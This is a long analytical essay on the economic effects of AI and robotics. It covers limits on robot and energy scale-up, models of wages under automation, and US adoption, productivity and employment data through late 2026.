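*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). But most of the recent growth came from robots that greet or guide people in places like shops and theme parks. Manufacturing took 13% of shipments in the first half of the year and warehouses took 5%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Together, those shares amount to about 4,000 robots.

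More spending could greatly increase the production of humanoid robots. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears between a robot's motors and its joints. Existing suppliers make enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if humanoid makers buy them all. Reducers don't need the ultra-clean factories that chips do, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase reducer output 10- to 30-fold. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

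Denain and Rivière consider it plausible that 5–10 million humanoid robots a year could be produced by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. Even if each robot did the work of five people, 10 million would replace only 50 million workers, less than a third of the American labour force. Their estimate leaves out robots that help to build robots, which would speed up production later.

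Skill is the tighter limit on humanoid robots at present. At a Chinese wheel-bearing factory, humanoids take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. About a dozen of the robots produced some 60,000 parts in a year. If each part needed one loading, one skilled worker could have loaded them all in a little over six weeks. A company that makes humanoids for clothing factories puts their efficiency at 20–30% of a person's, according to Qianjiang Evening News' *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成，但老板们已经坐不住了* (2026).

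In one of the more successful trials, a humanoid robot spent 11 months placing parts for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina and helped build more than 30,000 cars, according to Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026). Samsung plans to automate its factories fully or almost fully by 2030. But Melonee Wise, a former executive at the robot maker Agility Robotics, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* that nobody seemed to have found a use for several thousand humanoids in one facility. Without such uses, factories have little reason to buy the robots that suppliers could make.

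Binder argues that better AI would solve this, because the machinery is already good enough. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s and now use them for surgery. An AI that could do every job a person can do at a computer could also control such an arm. The argument is persuasive for an AI that can do every such job, but an AI could prove theorems without having all those abilities. The bearing factory's robots needed about 15,000 practice attempts before they could grip parts steadily, and oil on the floor and changing light still cause problems that laboratories don't reproduce well.

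Better design could also reduce the skill that robots need. Firms could rearrange production around simple machines, as they already do with welding arms on car lines. Toyota estimates that it may need about 400,000 robots from 2028, most of them conventional industrial machines, but it has not approved a budget for them, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026). The world makes about 570,000 robotic arms a year, and annual production has been doubling only every eight years.

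### Power plants and chip factories

Sunlight could supply far more energy than people use now. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the light falling on less than 2% of the oceans could supply a hundred times as much. Panels that turned a fifth of that light into electricity would need about five times the area. With today's designs, the panels in their calculation would take 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times the world's known and estimated deposits. Engineers could replace much of the copper with aluminium, and in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) Binder finds that scarcer minerals would barely slow growth. Oil is a more serious problem because building an economy four times as large by today's methods would use up most of what remains. Switching to solar or nuclear power would lengthen Binder's estimate of the doubling time to nearly two years.

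For the next decade, construction time matters more than the supply of sunlight. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a new power plant takes one to three years to build, not counting permits. A country with enough money can build many plants at once, but each still takes time to finish. Robots that worked around the clock might shorten the wait, but they would have to be built first.

Commenters on Binder's estimate disagreed about whether chip factories would hold growth back. One thought that production of the most advanced chips might be too complex to double every year, however much investors spent. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could start more chip factories early to allow for long construction times. That answer works if money can buy the necessary skills, but rivals with plenty of money have not managed to copy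 Zeiss's mirrors, which is a reason for doubt. Another commenter suggested using older kinds of chip, which don't need ASML's most advanced machines. They would use more electricity for the same work, but that might be acceptable if advanced chips were scarce.

### Clinical trials and permits

Some experiments go faster with more money. Suppose that researchers need to see 100 cases of a disease to judge whether a drug prevents it, and that 5% of the people in the trial fall ill each year. With 2,000 people the trial takes about a year, and with 20,000 it takes about five weeks. But a side effect that takes five years to appear would not show up in five weeks, however many people were in the trial. AI could help by choosing better drugs to test, so that fewer trials fail, and by simulating how a drug moves through the body, but doctors would still have to wait to see long-term effects.

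Other delays come from rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because such meetings require 15 days' public notice. More money or intelligence can't shorten a notice period, but a government can change the rule, and rapid growth elsewhere would give it a strong reason to.

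Binder, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, expects competition between states and between countries to wear such rules down. This argument is good for factories that make goods for export, but weaker for hospitals, housing and power lines, which have to be where people live. A country could therefore have booming robot factories and still take ten years to approve a railway.

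## What would happen to jobs, wages and spending

Even if AI and robots got past all these limits and could do every job, mental or physical, better than the best people, employers might still hire people. They already hire plenty of people who are worse at everything than someone else, and economists have had an explanation for this since David Ricardo's work on trade two centuries ago.

### Why a worse worker can still be worth hiring

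In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, first published in 2024, Smith (2026) describes a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals. He then applies the idea to AI with an example from medicine and engineering. He says only that the human doctor's other work would be worth much less than her medicine, so suppose her engineering would be worth $50 an hour.

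| Value produced in an hour | As a doctor | As an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| AI, using one unit of computing power | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| A person | $200 | $50 |

The AI is five times as good as the person at medicine and 40 times as good at engineering. If the AI does the engineering and the person sees patients, together they produce $2,200 an hour. If they swap, they produce $1,050. The AI gives up $2,000 of engineering for each hour it spends on medicine, while the person gives up only $50. Because the person gives up less to practice medicine, they have a comparative advantage in it, even though the AI is the better doctor.

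The argument requires something that limits AI but not people. Smith's main candidate is computing power, because the number of chips will always be finite and human brains don't use any. He thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that most people would keep well-paid and often familiar jobs. If income per person reached $10 million, he argues, people would readily pay $2,000 to see a doctor.

### What comparative advantage does not guarantee

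Comparative advantage implies that it is worth hiring the person at some wage, but that wage could be very low. In the example, an hour of computing power costs $2,000 because it earns that much in engineering. If chips became so plentiful that the price fell to $50, competition would push the price of an AI appointment down to $50 too, and nobody would pay more than $10 for a human appointment that did a fifth as much good. If computing power fell to $5, the human doctor would earn $1 per appointment, even though she would still have a comparative advantage in medicine. Barnett (2025) makes the same objection in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, arguing that the principle is compatible with any wage, including one too low to buy food.

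Smith replies that a richer society would find more valuable uses for AI and bid its price back up, however many chips there were. That could happen, but it might not. In his interview with Patel, Trammell describes Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, as the value of computation halving every 18 months because people run out of good uses for it so quickly. Patel mentions recent evidence that supports Smith. Renting an Nvidia H100 chip cost more in 2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had come out, because more capable AI had made each chip more useful.

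A wage of $10 might also buy a great deal if AI had made most things cheap. An hour of the doctor's work would still buy as much medical care from AI as she had provided in that hour. But she might not be able to afford things that AI can't easily make more of, such as land and energy, which Smith considers the real danger. Horses were still good at pulling things after cars arrived, but stables took up urban land and caring for horses took up people's time, and both had become more valuable for other uses. If the owners of data centres could outbid households for energy, people might be unable to afford fuel or even food.

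Smith doubts that governments would let this happen, and he favours limiting the land and energy that data centres use. He also points out that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so computing power seems to have other bottlenecks that don't affect people.

Barnett uses a standard formula in which output depends on technology, labour, capital and land. Suppose labour receives 60% of income, capital 35% and land 5%. If AI increased the workforce a hundredfold and nothing else changed, wages would fall by 84%. If capital also increased a hundredfold, wages would fall by only 21%, and a 26% improvement in technology would offset that fall. With these shares, a shortage of factories and equipment would hurt workers much more than a shortage of land. However, the formula keeps land's share of income at 5% no matter how scarce land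 becomes. If nothing could replace land, its share would rise and wages would fall further.

Barnett thinks innovation might keep wages up for many years, until technology approaches its physical limits and scarce resources begin to push wages down. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below the cost of survival before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125.

### A ceiling on wages

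In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) derives a general version of the $10 limit in the doctor example. He assumes that computing power keeps growing and that, with enough of it, AI could do every kind of work, including physical work.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can keep growing only if that work also grows or becomes endlessly more valuable. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests that hospitality, crafts and literature may be supplementary.

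AI would eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. If AI and people divided this work between them, AI's part would grow with the number of chips while the human part stayed the same size. Eventually an extra chip would add more by helping with the human part. People could still do bottleneck work alongside AI, and they might keep some supplementary work to themselves if automating it would take more computing power than it was worth.

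A worker in bottleneck work would then earn exactly what the computing power needed to replace them costs. In supplementary work, wages could be no higher than that cost, because AI would take over if people charged more. Wages would stop rising while output kept growing with the number of chips, so workers' share of income would fall towards zero. If AI did as much work as all people together, workers could receive at most half of all income. If computing power then tripled every year, roughly the recent pace for AI in the United States, that limit would fall to 1% in just over four years.

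Even so, Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before. If they earned less, some could move to a zone without AI, work as they used to and produce more than they were earning. The argument covers total wages, so someone whose rare skill AI learned to reproduce cheaply could still lose most of their pay. That loss could be sudden if computing power was already plentiful when AI learned the skill, but wages would adjust gradually if chips were the constraint.

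The argument also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A farm in the AI-free zone would have to compete with data centres for land. Restrepo replies that combined income from wages and land would still rise, but that would help only workers who owned land.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) finds that wages can fall a long way. In their model, machines take over tasks in order of the computing power each needs. Automation makes the economy more productive but squeezes people into fewer tasks. Investment adds machines, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages rise if investment keeps up with automation and fall if it doesn't.

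Wages can collapse well before machines can do everything. With the model's initial number of machines, this happens once about 82% of tasks can be automated. There are then too few machines to do all the tasks they could do, so people must do some of them, for the same pay as a machine.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | They keep rising, roughly in line with output |
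| Full automation in 20 years | All tasks | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Full automation in 5 years | All tasks | They collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at first, then a slow tail | They collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

Output grows by about 2% a year in the first scenario. With full automation it eventually grows by 18% a year, because Korinek and Suh assume that machines produce half their own value annually. If machines produced a third, as capital does now, the same formula would give just under 10%.

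In Korinek and Suh's full-automation scenarios, wages end up 64% below where they started. This is compatible with Restrepo's result. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing power and no other machines, and the wage in Korinek and Suh's model falls to exactly what people would earn without machines. Much of today's pay depends on having equipment to work with, and people in an AI-free zone would have to rent it. In the model, the cost of renting a machine roughly triples because owners can now earn so much from machines that run without people. Restrepo's argument therefore doesn't rule out a large fall in wages.

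Korinek and Suh's results also change considerably depending on what else their model includes. If AI speeds up research, better technology can lift wages again even though labour's share of income keeps falling. If a fixed resource such as minerals receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Governments could keep wages growing by slowing automation, but the economy would eventually forgo almost all the output that full automation would have made possible.

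Wages could also keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people. Korinek and Suh suggest priests and judges as examples, but say these jobs might not stay reserved if machines became much fairer judges, or if nobody could tell a robot priest from a human one.

### What people might still pay other people for

Some jobs might stay human because customers prefer it, even if no law requires it. *What will be scarce?* (Imas, 2026) gives the example of Starbucks, which automated more and more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop. Imas expects spending to move towards teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and the arts, where the person is part of what the customer pays for.

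One reason is Baumol's cost disease, in which work that machines can't speed up tends to become more expensive relative to everything else. Suppose a household spends $50 a week on manufactured goods and $50 on care, and the goods become 90% cheaper. If it keeps buying the two in the same proportions, it can afford 82% more of both, and it now spends $91 of its $100 on care. This strains hospitals with fixed budgets, but Imas calls it a feature because it keeps people employed. Aghion and colleagues find that the same effect can keep capital's share of income well below 100% even when automation is nearly complete.

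Imas gives more weight to rising incomes. He cites research by Diego Comin and co-authors, who attribute over 75% of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services to people wanting different things as they got richer. The highest-income American households already spend disproportionately on eating out, entertainment and education.

There is less evidence that people will pay extra for a human. In an experiment with art prints, bidders valued a human-made print 44% more if it was the only copy, compared with 21% more for an AI-made print. In another, people would pay roughly twice as much for an identical good when they learned that some others could not buy it, according to Fortune (2026). Both experiments are about exclusivity, and art buyers care unusually much about who made the work, so the results are weak evidence on whether patients would pay more for a human nurse. Restrepo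 asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if the alternative were an AI that was as good as the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired.

In the interview with Patel, Trammell raises a different objection by imagining a Mongolian centuries ago predicting the effects of automation. Thinking only of the goods that existed then, the Mongolian might have expected people to get their fill of yogurt, yurts and horses and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found many new machine-made things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects the same to happen again, though he says it could go either way.

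Imas accepts that this is possible, and that the labour share may shrink. But a small share of a much larger economy could still support today's wages. If output rose tenfold, workers would earn as much in total with 6% of income as they do now with 60%. That money would have to come from people, including the owners of the machines, choosing to buy human services. If the owners bought only machine-made goods and more machines, the economy could keep growing without paying anyone a wage.

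### What the extra output would be for

Writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy, Coyle complains that few studies of AI examine what higher productivity will be for. In her view, economies grow by solving problems that people care about, and a solved problem no longer drives growth. A monk copying manuscripts in 1450 might have expected the printing press to become the main source of growth. Within 50 years, presses were producing millions of books a year, but cheap books eventually let people spend their money on other things. Coyle predicts that value will move to human relationships, including the trust between companies and their customers.

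This is a good reason to expect AI's share of spending to shrink if AI succeeds. It is a weaker reason to expect slow growth, because people still have many expensive unsolved problems, such as cancer and ageing. Output could also grow without owners of capital wanting more consumer goods, because they could pay for machines that build more machines, which GDP would count as investment. Coyle's question would still apply later, when the owners had to decide what those machines should make.

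Another worry is that people who lose their wages couldn't buy what AI produced. A column in The Irish Times cites a calculation by the economist Paul Krugman about a $10 billion data centre in Virginia. The centre is expected to sustain about 100 jobs, while the same amount of capital elsewhere in the economy supports more than 10,000. But this shows only that less of the income goes to workers. The owners could still spend or invest the rest.

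Imas illustrates the problem with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for ten owners. Machines take over both jobs and could produce 10,000 items a day. The workers have no money, and each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts, so the island produces 200.

In a more realistic version, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20. If the labour share falls from 60% to 5%, output drops by nearly half, even though prices are 30% lower. A 5% share is far below the 45% in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, but output in this version would start to shrink once the share fell below 57%. The results are so pessimistic because the owners' savings disappear in the model.

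If the owners invested their savings instead, output need not fall, but investment would have to rise from 15% of output to over 50%. Imas considers this unrealistic unless there are many more profitable things to invest in. AI that could do every job might well create those opportunities, and some East Asian countries have saved 40% of their output, so 50% is conceivable. A shortage of buyers is more likely if AI is good enough to replace workers but creates few new investment opportunities.

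Imas also describes a model by Seth Benzell and co-authors in which the danger is too little saving. Young workers save for retirement out of their wages, so when automation lowers wages, there is less money for investment. In one simulation, national income first rises 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below its starting level. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off.

Imas concludes that AI probably won't make the economy shrink, though weak demand could slow its growth. Owners of capital may find new things to want, and governments could give everyone a share of capital income through a public fund, as Alaska does with its oil money. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become vastly better off even as wages collapse, because people also have other income, such as investment returns. For anyone without savings, that gain would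 depend on the government or charity.

### Which of these outcomes would look normal

In 1900, about 40% of American workers were in farming, and now fewer than 2% are. Workers moved into other jobs, and pay rose. If people moved from offices into care, teaching and hospitality in the same way, working life would look normal, even if labour's share of income fell a long way. It would also look normal if Smith is right that scarce computing power would leave people with familiar, well-paid jobs, although he thinks a few owners of AI might become extremely rich.

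Restrepo's economy is harder to classify as transformed or normal. Many people might go on cooking, performing and running hotels, and their working days could be much like today's. But their pay would no longer rise with output, and almost all income would go to the owners of computing power.

In Korinek and Suh's scenario, the economy might eventually look normal after a bout of automation, but people would have to live on collapsed wages for years before the recovery began. Institutions might not recover. Smith imagines AI taking over medicine for a decade and then being shifted to more valuable work, by which time the medical schools would have declined.

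If wages no longer covered the cost of living, economic life would not be normal, even if people were comfortable. Retired people already live without wages, but most of them spent decades earning their pensions. Ruan points out that work also gives people structure, company, status and bargaining power, which a monthly payment wouldn't replace. Restrepo's title refers to a similar loss. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that "we would not be missed" in a world where AI could do everything.

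## What adoption and economic data show up to late 2026

None of these outcomes had occurred by late 2026. The best data come from the United States, where output was growing somewhat faster than usual, companies were spending heavily on AI, and most people still had the same kind of job as before.

### Growth, productivity and the building boom

US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.5% in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.2% in the second, according to Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026). Growth rose to 4.3% in the third quarter, the fastest pace in three years, or 4.4% when measured by incomes instead of spending, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). The average since 1947 is 3.1%, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). But the economy had barely grown at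 the end of 2025, so output in the third quarter was only about 2.3% higher than a year earlier.

Labour productivity growth jumped to an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, but productivity rose 2.1% over the whole year, The Tribune reported before the government raised its GDP estimate. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. AI doesn't explain the timing of this improvement very well. Revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) put productivity growth at 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, so growth slowed while AI was improving and more firms were using it.

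Investment in AI is much easier to see. Spending on information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter and spending on software at 9.6%, according to the early estimate in Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). But much of the equipment came from abroad. When an American company buys $1 billion of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 billion. Statisticians subtract imports because GDP measures domestic production, so the purchase leaves American GDP unchanged.

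Estimates of how much AI spending adds to growth once imports are subtracted differ considerably. Federal Reserve economists estimate that it added 0.73 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, about a third of the 2.1% growth then reported, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics put the direct boost at around 0.2 points. In the third quarter, imports of computers and chips almost exactly offset investment in computers and software, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), though that comparison doesn't separate out the construction of data centres and power stations. So the equipment boom directly explains little of the third quarter's strong growth.

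Estimates of AI investment can't be much more exact because the national accounts have no line for AI, as the Fed economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) explain in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. The figures for computers include ordinary office machines, and company accounts also mix AI equipment with other assets. Servers and networking gear made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025.

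The boom also affects growth indirectly. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026), the economist Dean Baker attributes much of the rise in consumer spending to AI-driven gains in share prices. But he thinks AI is taking builders and other resources away from other projects, and investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025.

If AI were already making its users much more productive, productivity should be growing faster in the industries that use it most. Soto and colleagues compare industries by how exposed their work is to AI and find that productivity has grown faster in finance, information and professional services than in construction or hospitality, but that the trend in each group has been fairly steady. Something other than AI probably accounts for most of the difference.

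### How many firms use AI, and how much

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau sends about 200,000 businesses a survey asking whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Adoption has run slightly ahead of what firms expected. Between December and May, 20–23% thought they would be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

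Half of American firms will be using AI in about three years if the share using it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, or in less than two years if it keeps growing by the same percentage. Either would be far faster than the spread of electricity.

Changes in the wording of the Census Bureau's survey can affect comparisons of AI use over time. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". In September 2025, about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes. By February 2026, when the question covered any business function, about 30% did. Since October 19, 2026, because of an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead. This seems to have made little difference so far; 25.0% of firms said yes in the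 second survey after the change.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms employed 32% of workers. The first figure gives a firm with three employees the same weight as Walmart. Other sources give higher figures because they cover different groups. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026, but the data come from customers of Ramp, a corporate spending management company. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025.

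Using AI in the past two weeks could mean drafting a single email with it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for only an hour and a half a week on average. More than 80% of firms said AI had affected neither their employment nor their productivity over the previous three years.

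A Goldman Sachs survey in August 2026 found a similar gap among small business owners who had attended the bank's training programme. Of these owners, 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Still, the share of users relying on AI for financial analysis and planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026.

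Korinek and colleagues estimate that people did 1.4% of their work with AI in mid-2026. This share is the most useful number for the economy as a whole.

### Paid projects and rewritten programs

Firms' use of AI may lag well behind what it can do. To measure AI's capabilities, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. On average, a project took the freelancer about 29 hours and cost about $630. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

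The index is the percentage of projects that pass. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for the company's new model Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A steady rise in such a score can suddenly make the AI worth trying. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, and trying the AI first costs $70, mostly for someone's time checking the result. If the AI succeeds 2.5% of the time, the client still has to hire the freelancer for nearly every project, and the average cost is $655, more than hiring the freelancer from the start. At 41.3%, the average cost falls to about $420, a saving of 30%. The AI becomes worth trying here at a success rate of about 12%, which the best agents passed some time between those two dates.

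The index is better evidence about the economy than a mathematics test, because its projects are real products that people paid for. But it doesn't mean that AI could take over 41% of remote jobs. The projects have complete written briefs, whereas freelancers often have to find out what a client wants, and an employee may spend the day in meetings about work that has no brief.

Some programmers have already used AI to rewrite large programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work,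 with a team's support. The AI cost about $120,000, and the engineer thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

Software rewrites suit AI unusually well because the old program specifies what the new one has to do, and its tests quickly reveal many of the mistakes. The adopters also had close ties to AI products, since Anthropic had bought Bun in late 2025 and GitHub sells Copilot. A hospital or an insurer has neither advantage. Still, these teams got a large benefit without decades of reorganisation, so adoption can follow capability within months where checking is easy and nobody has to give permission.

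The rewrites also add little to measured GDP. Official statisticians generally value software that a firm writes for itself at the cost of writing it, so the cheaper a rewrite is, the less it adds to measured investment.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The labour market as a whole seems to have changed little. The Tribune reported that employers had 7.5 million vacancies in September 2026 and laid off 1.6 million people, about as many as in August. The best-known evidence of harm concerns a much smaller group.

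In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records for millions of American workers to track employment by age and by occupations' exposure to AI, starting before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, even in comparisons within the same firm. For software developers of that age, employment in July 2025 was nearly 20% below its late 2022 peak. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The losses were also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do the work for them, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

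The main reason to doubt that AI caused the fall in young developers' employment is timing. The fall started around the time of ChatGPT's release, but a year later only 3–5% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Interest rates had also risen steeply in 2022, and technology companies were ending a hiring spree. Comparing jobs within a firm rules out causes that affect the whole firm equally, but not a decision to save money by hiring fewer junior programmers. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025), from the Budget Lab at Yale, found that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than when the internet arrived, and that the faster change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

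In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that using chatbots had made no detectable difference to Danish workers' earnings or hours by the end of 2024. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including programmers, accountants and teachers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared workers who had taken up chatbots with those who hadn't, before and after the chatbots arrived. Users said that AI saved them about 3% of their time, but the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1%.

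The two studies could both be right. The Danish one mostly measures what happened to people who already had these jobs, while the American one finds losses among people at the start of their careers. Soto and colleagues cite research on American résumés and job advertisements which suggests that AI has affected young workers through slower hiring rather than layoffs. Danish employers might also behave differently from American ones, and the Danish data end before AI agents became very useful.

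Newer evidence on jobs is inconclusive. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. They also found that young people's chances of starting a job in exposed occupations had fallen by about 14% since 2022, but this result was barely statistically significant. Anthropic's economic policy framework (2026) cites this study and the payroll study as evidence that entry-level employment has already grown more slowly in the most exposed occupations. Korinek and colleagues describe the evidence on starting wages in such jobs as mixed.

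Few firms say AI has led them to cut jobs. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners using AI reported no change in their workforce, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added them. In the Census working paper, 2% reported AI-related job cuts, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* (2026). But a manager who decides not to replace a departing graduate might not call that a job cut, so these surveys could miss the kind of change the payroll study found.

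The fall would barely show up in national statistics either. If young workers in the most exposed jobs made up 2% of the workforce and their employment fell by 13%, total employment would fall by about a quarter of a percent, even if none of them found other work. Low unemployment therefore isn't evidence against the payroll study, though it is good evidence that most workers have not yet seen a similar fall in employment.

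### Whether the statistics are lagging

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Firms had been buying computers for decades, yet American productivity was growing by only about 1.5% a year. This became known as the Solow paradox. From the mid-1990s growth rose to nearly 3% a year, and many economists credited computers, but after about ten years growth slowed again.

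*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) offers an explanation for such delays. A new technology requires firms to train people and redesign their work, and statisticians count the cost of this but mostly not its value. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, forming a J on a graph. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce $10 million of output a year, and five of them then spend a year reorganising its work around AI. Output falls to $9.5 million, so measured productivity drops by 5%, although the firm has built something valuable. If output then rises to $11 million, measured productivity jumps by 16%, but the firm is only 10% more productive than it was at the start.

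Time spent on reorganisation could be hiding part of AI's effect on productivity, but probably not a large part. To hide a 1% gain across the economy, firms would have to spend about 1% of all working time on reorganisation, or 24 minutes a week for each full-time worker. That is possible, since many people are experimenting with AI. Hiding a 10% gain would take four hours a week per worker, and the surveys show no sign of reorganisation on that scale. In the Goldman Sachs survey, about three-quarters of the owners using AI had no formal policy on how employees should use it.

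The low depth of use explains the quiet statistics more simply. If people do 1.4% of work with AI and are 35% more productive when they do, the formula that Korinek and colleagues use gives a gain in total factor productivity of

0.60 × 0.014 × 0.30 = 0.0025,

or a quarter of a percent in total (0.30 is the natural logarithm of 1.35). The November revision of a single quarter's GDP changed the level of output by nearly as much. Nobody could pick out an effect of that size, even if statisticians measured everything perfectly.

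Timing also explains some of the gap. Anthropic published the 41.3% score nearly six weeks after the end of the latest quarter with GDP figures. Soto and colleagues add that most AI experiments time a single task, such as writing a piece of code, and that weak links elsewhere in a firm may keep the gain from raising its output.

Using the J-curve to promise a boom without saying when is an excuse, because a failed technology would also produce costs first and no visible gains. The Slovenian newspaper Delo argues in a commentary that a slow response shows neither that a technology has failed nor that a leap is coming. Evidence for the J-curve would have to show that firms are making the hidden investment, such as staff hours spent on retraining and redesign, and that productivity then rises at those same firms.

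### Telling a small effect from the start of a large one

The data up to late 2026 could reflect either a modest effect that will stay modest or the early stage of a steep rise. GDP has barely diverged so far between the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, but the share of work for which people use AI differs widely between them, and that difference should be visible well before it affects GDP much. The table assumes that this share grows at a steady percentage rate in each scenario.

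| Share of all human work done with AI | Mid-2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest scenario | 1.4% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4% |
| Substantial scenario | 1.4% | 3.5% | 6.5% | 12% |
| Extreme scenario | 1.4% | 5.2% | 12.5% | 30% |

By the end of 2028, the extreme scenario has about four times as much work done with AI as the modest one. No official survey directly measures the amount of work done with AI every month, and the usual question of whether a firm used AI at all is not a substitute. If surveys asked people how many hours they worked with AI and how much time it saved them, economists could tell the scenarios apart in about two years.

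Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening gap in productivity growth between industries highly exposed to AI and the rest, productivity gains following firms' AI investment, and a lasting change in employment among exposed groups. If the employment losses Brynjolfsson and colleagues found were an early effect of AI, they should spread to workers in their thirties and forties as AI improves. If they came from high interest rates and the end of a hiring spree, young programmers' employment should recover when those pressures ease.

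Freelance work offers an earlier test. If AI can do four in ten freelance projects well enough for a paying client, as results on the *Remote Labor Index* suggest, prices and hiring in fields like animation and data analysis should fall noticeably during 2027. If they don't, the index probably leaves out something clients care about.

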